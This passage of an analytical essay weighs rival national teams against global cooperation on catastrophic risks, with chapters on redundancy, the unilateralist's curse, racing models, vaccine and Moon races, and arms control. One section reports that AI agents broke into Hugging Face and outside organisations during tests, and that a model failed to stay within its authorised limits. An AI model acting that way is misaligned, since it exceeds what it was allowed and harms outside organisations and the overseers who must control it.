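Each new team adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because another team has probably succeeded already. The risk that each new team adds shrinks much more slowly. Even if the teams are independent, the tenth adds about 3.9 percentage points to the chance of success and 1.7 to the chance of disaster, while the thirtieth adds about 0.5 to the chance of success and 1.1 to the chance of disaster.

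Having many teams helps with best-shot problems such as asteroid deflection, where one success is enough and a failed attempt usually costs only money. It increases the risk in weakest-link problems such as the escape of an engineered pathogen, because an accident could happen at any of the laboratories. Some research involves both kinds of problem, since a laboratory that might find a vaccine could also release the virus by accident.

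### Ten small teams or one large one

Lerner doesn't estimate how often his team of fifty would succeed. The large team would be the better choice if it succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time, or more than 38 per cent if the small teams often succeeded or failed together. Some tasks are also too big for any team of five. The main trials of the first Covid-19 vaccines, for example, each enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers.

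Research on team size gives Lerner some support. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it had built on. Small teams more often took a field in a new direction, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it didn't arise simply because more original people preferred small ones.

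This is a good reason to keep small teams in the search for new ideas, but a weaker reason to rely on them to turn an idea into a working defence. A disruptive paper can also be wrong.

The Manhattan Project was a single, centrally managed organisation that pursued competing methods in case some failed. Its managers did not know which way of producing bomb material would work, so they paid for several methods of enriching uranium and for reactors to make plutonium. They also developed two bomb designs. In 1944 scientists found that the simpler one would not work with plutonium, and the managers moved many more people to the other design.

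### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and then use the output that most versions produce, in the hope that no two versions will contain the same mistake. The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, to determine from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

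Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one student checked for only one of the two angles that mean three points lie on a straight line.

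Lerner hopes that groups from different cultures will make different mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved students from both universities, but comparing two American computer science departments is a weak test of his hope. The programs were also short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

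*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), explains that teams that never communicate can still fail together because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Suppose that every team gets 99 cases in 100 right, and half of all teams get the remaining, hard case wrong. Each team then fails in 0.5 per cent of cases. If two teams failed independently, both would fail in one case in 40,000. But both fail in a quarter of the hard cases, which is one case in 400, or a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

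Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did considerably worse than some single programs. Hatton (1997) reanalysed the same data in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* and suggested that several average versions may be better than one good one. Lerner is therefore right that several teams usually beat one, but multiplying their failure rates greatly exaggerates the gain.

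Engineers can also require teams to use different methods or programming languages, as Airbus did for the flight-control software of its A320. Boeing decided against separate software teams for its 777 because separation would have restricted conversations that help engineers find mistakes in the requirements. Scientists who study catastrophic risks face a similar choice. If they share their work, they can correct one another's errors, but they may also adopt one another's assumptions.

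A global institution could require its teams to use different methods, while separate countries may choose the same method without knowing it, or depend on the same tools. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, but if one model writes them all, they may share the same flaws.

### Redundancy that backfires

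After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One of them might be working for the terrorists. Guards might also pay less attention because they expected their colleagues to notice an intruder, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

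Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security force. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about a single fault, such as a traitor, defeating the whole system. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites interviews as evidence that larger guard forces had harmful side effects at some American plants. But he points out that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and that Sagan's argument shows only that officials must think carefully about numbers.

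A similar problem can arise when governments expand research on defences against biological weapons. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that developed such defences, but he died before he could stand trial. By then the government had responded to the letters by greatly expanding this research, which gave more people access to dangerous germs.

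Countries that free-ride are like guards who leave the work to their colleagues. If ten countries could each watch for new diseases but each expects the other nine to do it, the world may have less protection than Lerner's arithmetic suggests.

### The unilateralist's curse

Separate decisions can lead to disaster even if everyone making them is careful and wants the best for humanity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide the costs are too high, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic country has in effect decided for everybody, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

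In their model, each party makes an honest but imperfect estimate of an action's value. Suppose the true value is −1, meaning the action would do harm, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action would do good. The chance that at least one party makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four parties, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty.

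One historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The argument from externalities concerns countries that gain at others' expense, whereas Austin made an honest mistake. Making governments more public-spirited would not remove the risk of such mistakes.

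Deciding together can help, but how much depends on the voting rule. If any of five countries may take the harmful action alone, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will. If a majority must agree, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Suppose instead that the action would do good, with a true value of +1, and that any of the five may veto it. The chance that at least one will wrongly block it is also 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council veto as an example of this problem. If nearly two hundred states each had a veto, the action would almost certainly fail.

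The 3 per cent figure has the same weakness as Lerner's one in a million, because it assumes the five countries make independent errors. If four of them adopt the opinion of the fifth, the chance of a bad decision goes back up to 16 per cent. Countries that decide together therefore benefit from forming their own opinions first.

Independent parties can also reduce the danger without a common institution. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each party should be if it cannot consult the others. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial actions are equally likely, a party should act only if it estimates the action's value at above 0.54 when two parties could act, and above 1 when four could. The rule works only if every party follows it and knows roughly how many others could act.

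*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Many people who ignored the majority made valuable discoveries or exposed abuses. When such people were wrong, others could usually repair the damage. History is a poorer guide to actions that could destroy civilisation, because nobody would be left to record the failures.

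### Groupthink in scientific panels

Lerner's main scientific example of groupthink is the fear of global cooling in the 1970s. He acknowledges that some scientists were more tentative than the press, but writes that many climatologists forecast cooling. For *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck reviewed the scientific literature and found 71 relevant papers from 1965 to 1979. Of these, 7 predicted cooling, 44 predicted warming and 20 did neither.

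Cooling was therefore a minority view among scientists who published on the subject. They had no global panel to impose a common opinion, because governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) until 1988. Even the 1975 American report that Lerner calls "casually apocalyptic" said scientists had reached no consensus on how large or rapid a cooling would be.

The IPCC is a better test, because hundreds of scientists have to agree on its reports and government representatives approve the summaries line by line. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists, including the IPCC's authors, have tended to understate the danger. They attribute this to a culture in which scientists value restraint and distrust dramatic claims.

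In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out a possible acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel considered the published research inadequate. It raised its projections in 2013. The 2007 assessment also overstated the danger in one case, claiming that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC withdrew that claim three years later.

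One panel's record cannot show how every global body would behave. But scientists who must agree on a text may well leave out a disaster that only a few of them consider plausible. This is a serious weakness in a body meant to warn of catastrophes, although Lerner worries more that experts will concentrate on a fashionable danger.

The Covid-19 pandemic supports his general point better than global cooling does. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that the virus was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists urged health authorities to recognise that it could spread through the air, but the WHO did not clearly accept this until 2021. Japanese experts had already noticed clusters of infection in badly ventilated places, and by March 2020 their government was warning people to avoid closed, crowded spaces.

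Japan was free to do this because the WHO could only advise it. A world health authority that could impose one policy on every country might have delayed the Japanese warning. Lerner's objection is therefore strong against a body that can forbid countries to act on their own experts' advice, and much weaker against one that collects evidence and makes recommendations.

People can also come to think alike without belonging to one institution. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the number of crimes of a given type. When students saw one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate.

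### When countries can learn from each other's rules

Lerner's argument for policy experiments is strongest when a bad rule mainly harms the country that adopted it. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, West Germany, Britain and many other countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the American government, refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few of them were American.

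A world regulator might have allowed thalidomide everywhere, as West Germany did, and spread the harm to the United States. It might instead have blocked the drug everywhere, as Frances Kelsey did at the US Food and Drug Administration, and prevented the harm in other countries. Nobody could have known in advance which it would do. Having separate regulators limited the damage, and many governments later tightened their own drug laws.

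Governments do sometimes copy what works. In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), Craig Volden studied an American programme that provides health insurance for children from poorer families. He found that states were more likely to copy the policies of other states that had succeeded in insuring more of these children. The states were experimenting within a federal programme, for which Congress supplied most of the money and set some common rules.

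Such comparisons reveal much less about rare disasters. Suppose one country's laboratory rules leave a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year and another's leave a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years there is about a 90 per cent chance that neither country has had an accident, so the two sets of rules will probably look equally safe.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, testers need about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a safety system fails no more than once in a thousand uses. By the same calculation, a government would need about 4,600 years without an accident to be equally confident that its yearly risk was no more than 0.1 per cent. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low, experiments cannot establish that separately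 written programs fail independently. Governments can learn faster from near misses and inspections, provided they share the results.

A failed experiment can itself be the catastrophe. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, the virus reached other countries before they could learn from the mistake. If it had been much deadlier, they might not have been able to use the lesson.

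### One agreement with many teams

Countries can agree to limit the dangerous part of a line of research and leave the rest open to any team, as they have done with smallpox. In 1978 the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked upstairs. Governments then moved or destroyed their remaining samples, until only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia officially held the live virus. A WHO committee reviews what they do with it. Companies elsewhere have still worked on defences, including a Danish firm's safer vaccine and an American firm's antiviral drug.

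The arrangement limits the number of participants in work where an accident could harm everyone, while allowing many in work where one success is enough. Fifty official collections would have created more places from which the virus could escape. The protection is still incomplete, because nobody can prove that no other country kept the virus.

An international body can also fund several separate efforts toward the same goal. During the pandemic, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities finance, supported more than ten Covid-19 vaccine candidates based on several technologies. At CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments founded by treaty, two teams built detectors of different designs to look for the Higgs boson. They analysed their data separately, and both announced in 2012 that they had found a new particle. A fault in the accelerator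 they shared could have affected both teams' results, but a fault in one detector could not have affected the other team's data.

Governments could require every frontier AI developer to pass safety tests while letting each country design its own tests. If they wanted common tests, they could ask two groups with different methods to carry them out. Either arrangement would preserve most of the variety that Lerner values.

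The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve less of it, because some of the banned research might have shown how to control AI systems.

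## Does national rivalry help or harm safety?

Lerner thinks teams working separately do better when they are also trying to beat each other, because people work hardest for the glory of their own group. In support, Lerner quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that emulation among neighbouring states "is an obvious source of improvement".

Hume's essay on the rise of the arts and sciences supports a milder claim, that jealous neighbours improve knowledge by looking for faults in each other's work. They can't do this if the work is secret, and Hume had in mind countries that traded with one another and read one another's books. He thought that foreigners corrected the French enthusiasm for Descartes, and that the most severe scrutiny of Isaac Newton's theory also came from abroad. He said he cared more about another advantage of small states, the limits they place on their rulers' power.

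Lerner's two main modern examples are the Manhattan Project and the moon landing.

### The atomic bomb

Lerner describes the Manhattan Project as an American operation that accepted "minimal and grudging assistance" from Britain late in the effort. The help was certainly grudging. In August 1942 John Anderson, the British minister in charge, proposed going beyond an exchange of information, and the Americans put off a decision, according to Los Alamos Science (1983). They probably thought Britain had nothing useful left to offer. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter with the Quebec Agreement a year later.

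The word "minimal" is harder to defend. In 1940 two refugee physicists in England, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons others had assumed. A British committee codenamed MAUD built on their work. Its draft report reached the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant in July 1941, days after a report by the US National Academy of Sciences had disappointed Bush, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Members of the British team later led several groups at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division there, called their help "absolutely essential" to its work. The project's official history gave them far less credit, and Sabine Lee's *Crucial? Helpful? Practically Nil?* examines the dispute. Britain also had a formal say in using the weapon.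 *Britain and Hiroshima* describes its agreement to the attacks on Japan as "blanket consent".

But Britain could not have built the bomb alone. Andrew Brown, in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, writes that Anderson told Churchill the necessary plants were out of the question in wartime. Cooperation also put secrets at risk, which is why Conant had at first wanted to keep the British out. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) concludes that events proved him right. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team, became the most important atomic spy of the war.

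The United States was racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany, but in late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter a German bomb, and he left before Christmas. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why, so he said he wanted to be nearer his family. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. The project continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three months after Germany surrendered.

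Lerner offers the Manhattan Project as a model for dealing with existential threats. But the German bomb that prompted the project turned out not to exist, and the project helped create the danger Lerner puts first on his list of threats from human activity, thermonuclear war. Los Alamos already had a group doing experiments for the hydrogen bomb. Still, nobody in Washington in 1941 could have known how little Germany would do, and once physicists had discovered fission, some government would probably have built a bomb eventually. The project is good evidence that a frightened country can build something very quickly, but not that the result will make people safer.

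### The Moon

Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave NASA a deadline and a large budget, which peaked in the mid-1960s at more than 4 per cent of the American government's spending. The agency landed two men on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

Haste led to deaths in both countries' space programs. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. The flight director Gene Kranz later recalled telling his staff that they had cared too much about the schedule. Three months later the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in a new spacecraft, the Soyuz, although all three of its uncrewed tests had gone wrong. Its parachutes failed and he died. After the Apollo fire, NASA grounded its astronauts for about twenty months while engineers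 rebuilt the spacecraft, and it still met Kennedy's deadline. A country in a race can therefore stop after an accident, at least if it has time to spare. The people killed in these accidents had chosen to take the risk, and nobody abroad was endangered.

Lerner draws on the speech of September 1962 in which Kennedy vowed that America would be first. A year later Kennedy asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition, and he proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. The joint expedition never happened, but the two countries agreed on some rules while they raced. In January 1967 they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit.

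Rivalry with the Soviet Union did not sustain American lunar exploration for long. After the United States won the race to the Moon, NASA cancelled three planned landings, and the last astronauts left the Moon in 1972. Such short-lived effort is a problem for dangers such as asteroids, which somebody has to watch for indefinitely.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccines are a better test of Lerner's claim, because the race was to develop something protective. In January 2020 the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen let a colleague in Australia publish the genetic sequence of the new virus, apparently without official permission. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within two days. National programmes then paid for much of the development and production. The United States alone committed more than $10 billion through Operation Warp Speed. But the first vaccine Britain authorised, in December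 2020, came from a German company, BioNTech, and its American partner, Pfizer. The vaccines were developed quickly through a mixture of shared data, national money and companies that worked across borders.

National pride did some harm. Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial, and named it Sputnik V after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. The vaccine later appeared to work well, but many Russians distrusted it. In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against China's vaccine, which was the first widely available to them.

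In *Race to the Bottom*, a study of competition in science, Hill and Stein (2025) note that time pressure probably also caused an error in the trial of the vaccine that AstraZeneca developed with Oxford University. Some volunteers received half doses by mistake, which made scientists less confident in the results. But competitors could also restrain each other. In September 2020, when President Trump was pressing for a vaccine before the election, nine companies jointly promised not to seek approval until a large trial had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective.

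### How racing can make every team less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model what happens when teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. They had AI in mind, but the model applies to any technology where finishing first brings a large reward.

Each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen precautions of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets a value from 0 to 1, which is lower the more it dislikes that rival. At the highest level of enmity in the model, a rival's success is as bad as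 a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions is slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to spoil a victory it would have had anyway. It keeps cutting until the two effects balance. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose from spoiling a victory, so every team takes fewer precautions. When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', each chooses precautions of μ/(e × n), up to a limit of 1, where μ is the maximum skill, e the enmity and n the number of teams.

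The table gives the chance of disaster when the maximum skill is 2 and enmity is at its highest level, 1. The figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because some teams learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own skill takes more risks if it is weak. If all the teams know each other's skills, the leader cuts its precautions when a rival is close behind, and takes every precaution only when it has a large lead. In all three versions, the most skilled team wins, as it would have if every team had been careful, so cutting precautions adds danger without changing the winner.

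Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. With five teams that know nothing about skill, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

One of their results supports Lerner. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than haste, adding teams can make the race safer. With a maximum skill of 6 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

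The model also leaves out two things that could make racing less dangerous. It treats precautions only as a delay, but a commenter on LessWrong's *AI Arms Race* suggests that developers may need some safety to make a system that works at all. It also fixes the number of teams, so no team can learn that a rival has dropped out. Such knowledge can reduce the danger. For example, better information about Germany in 1942 might have removed the main reason for the Manhattan Project.

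### What competition does to scientists' work

Hill and Stein tested whether real competitors cut corners by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database records how well each structure fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality. Scientists have good reason to hurry, because a project that finishes second is nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*.

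Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how often others would cite its structure, then compared highly promising proteins with unpromising ones. The promising ones were over 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished the promising proteins' structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

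Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that were tasked with mapping as many proteins as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of them. The quality of these groups' work fell much less as the proteins became more promising. The comparison suggests that competition shortened work on the promising proteins by over four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The public groups also released their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper, so competing for credit can delay the sharing of results even when it speeds up the work.

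Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that another team was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that they had no competitors expected to take 17. The first group planned only slightly fewer checks, and its score for care was about 3 per cent lower. Researchers in most other fields gave similar answers. Finishing in a third less time would be worth so small a loss of care, which supports Lerner's argument, though scientists may not admit how much less careful they would be.

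Later teams repaired most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. The first improvement took about three years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Biology can tolerate this delay because a poor protein structure does no harm before someone corrects it, but an engineered virus that escapes from a hurried laboratory can harm people before anyone fixes the mistake.

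### AI companies under pressure

In 2026 AI companies provided evidence on both sides. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking full precautions only when no competitor is close behind.

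That summer, however, both leading American companies stopped some of their work. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

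The training pauses are modest evidence that rivals can restrain themselves. They were short, they followed actual break-ins, and each company may have found it easier to stop because the other was in similar trouble. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is stronger evidence, because the company gave up expected sales on the basis of its own tests. Nobody can tell how much longer either company would have paused without competitors.

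These companies are a poor guide to how governments would behave. Both are based in San Francisco and answer to the same courts and regulators, and neither is a military threat to the other. Enmity, in the model's sense, is probably much higher between the United States and China, which would make both less careful. The EA Forum's *AI race* adds that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely. However, two governments could agree to slow down, which competition law might forbid companies to do.

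### When rivalry helps

Rivalry is most useful when rivals are competing to develop a protective technology and haste harms only those who hurry. Vaccine development came fairly close to meeting both conditions. A company that rushed a bad vaccine would have injured its own customers and lost their trust, while every good vaccine could help people in other countries. The race to the Moon met only the second condition, and the race to build the atomic bomb met neither. A race to build more powerful AI also meets neither if a mistake could harm people everywhere. Competition to find better ways of controlling AI could be useful, as long as those methods did not also make dangerous systems easier to build.

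Some technologies that protect people can also endanger them. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. A race for a vaccine could also be dangerous if a laboratory, in its hurry, let the virus escape.

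## What cooperation costs in time, accountability and concentrated power

Lerner complains that advocates of cooperation between states understate its drawbacks. Most of these are ordinary, such as long negotiations and delayed inventions. The gravest drawback, though much less likely, is that an institution meant to prevent a catastrophe could become a dictatorship that nobody can escape.

### Years of talks

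By December 2021, governments had spent eight years under a United Nations convention discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human operator. Most of them wanted rules, but they found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion, according to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022). A ban on all nuclear tests has taken far longer. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, and governments adopted a treaty in 1996. It is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have never done so.

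Some talks are faster. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took about nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. A late agreement is also better than none, so long talks do harm mainly when they delay or distort other policies. Governments may put off their own safety rules while they wait for common ones. They may also build weapons to trade them away. In the 1980s the Reagan administration urged Congress to pay for the MX nuclear missile partly because cancelling it would weaken American negotiators in Geneva.

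Delay matters more when a technology is changing quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, eight years of talks would span eighty years of progress at the old rate, and a treaty might be obsolete by the time it was finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse want talks to start earlier because they think some agreements, such as one to share power after advanced AI arrives, are feasible only beforehand.

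### What reluctant states get in return

Negotiators can save time by giving reluctant governments what they want. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to finish a treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, after years of failure. They succeeded by leaving out underground tests, because banning those would have required inspections they could not agree on. To win over American generals and senators, President Kennedy also promised a vigorous programme of underground testing. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

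The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave Russia bargaining power because, after the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Its terms already suited Russia, which only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level. The collapse of Soviet industry had cut them by about a third, so Russia could comply without doing anything and had spare permits to sell. It ratified the protocol in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

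Trager observes that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. He suggests letting a few countries develop and even stockpile autonomous weapons, provided they help stop others from getting them. Countries that gave up the weapons would receive security guarantees. Strong states might accept this, but a major drawback is that the countries best able to misuse the weapons would be allowed to keep them.

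### Benefits that arrive late or never

Golden Rice is a genetically engineered crop that supplies vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Scientists announced it in 2000, but strict rules on engineered crops helped keep it out of farmers' fields for two decades. One source of caution was the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that lets countries refuse imports of living engineered organisms even when it is not scientifically certain that they are harmful. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India. Regulation was only partly responsible for that loss, because breeders also struggled to produce varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice.

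Such losses can be weighed against the protection an agreement offers from catastrophe. Suppose a new technology would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, and an agreement delays it by five years. Five million people die who would have been cured. The agreement still saves more lives than are lost, in expectation, if it also reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people, and the reduction is more than about 0.06 percentage points.

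The more benefit people expect from a technology, the more risk reduction they should require from an agreement that slows it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to about 300 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive today, the agreement would have to lower the chance of extinction by 3.75 percentage points to offset those deaths. The required reduction is much smaller if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

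### Inspectors and false reassurance

Inspections cost relatively little money. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year checking nuclear material around the world. The larger drawback is what inspectors may see. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the UN replaced the inspection body that December. The inspectors had also destroyed large stocks of Iraqi chemical weapons, but the spying gives other governments a reason to refuse inspections.

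Inspections can intrude on private life too. The American writer Robert Wright asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their lives or over their freezers, which an international inspector might search for anthrax. His question is a good reply to people who reject all inspection on principle, but it depends on inspectors searching only where they have evidence. The policing that Bostrom described for easily made weapons would monitor everyone all the time. Inspectors of frontier AI would mostly visit data centres, at least while training still requires large ones.

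An agreement can also make people feel safer than they are, as the Biological Weapons Convention did while the Soviet Union was breaking it. In a more recent case, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2017 the American national security adviser, Susan Rice, said that Syria had verifiably surrendered its stockpile. That April a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN-backed investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

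The false reassurance came more from politicians than from inspectors, who had already reported gaps in Syria's declaration. The 1,300 tonnes were also no longer available for further attacks. Trager argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons matter even when states violate them, partly because scientists can't admit to working on such weapons. He concedes that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the bans.

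### Sharing nuclear technology

Some agreements may spread the technology that people fear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, gives members an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in return for their restraint. But scientists trained to run a reactor know much of what a weapons programme requires, and reactors produce plutonium. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

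In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no kind of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and that suppliers should reconsider giving it.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig blamed a narrower kind of help. He found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if others had given them bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If only this sensitive help makes proliferation more likely, countries can withhold it and keep selling ordinary reactors. Kroenig also responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear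 Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

Cause and effect are hard to separate in this dispute, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance*, combines statistics with case studies, which according to the Rising Powers Initiative include American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981. All three recipients were already seeking nuclear weapons or later did so, but Libya and Iraq never built any, and Iran had built none by 2012, when the book was published.

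In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller accepts that civil nuclear programmes give a country more of the skills it needs for a bomb, but argues that they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. A country that depends on foreign fuel for its power stations, for example, risks blackouts if it breaks its promise not to build a bomb.

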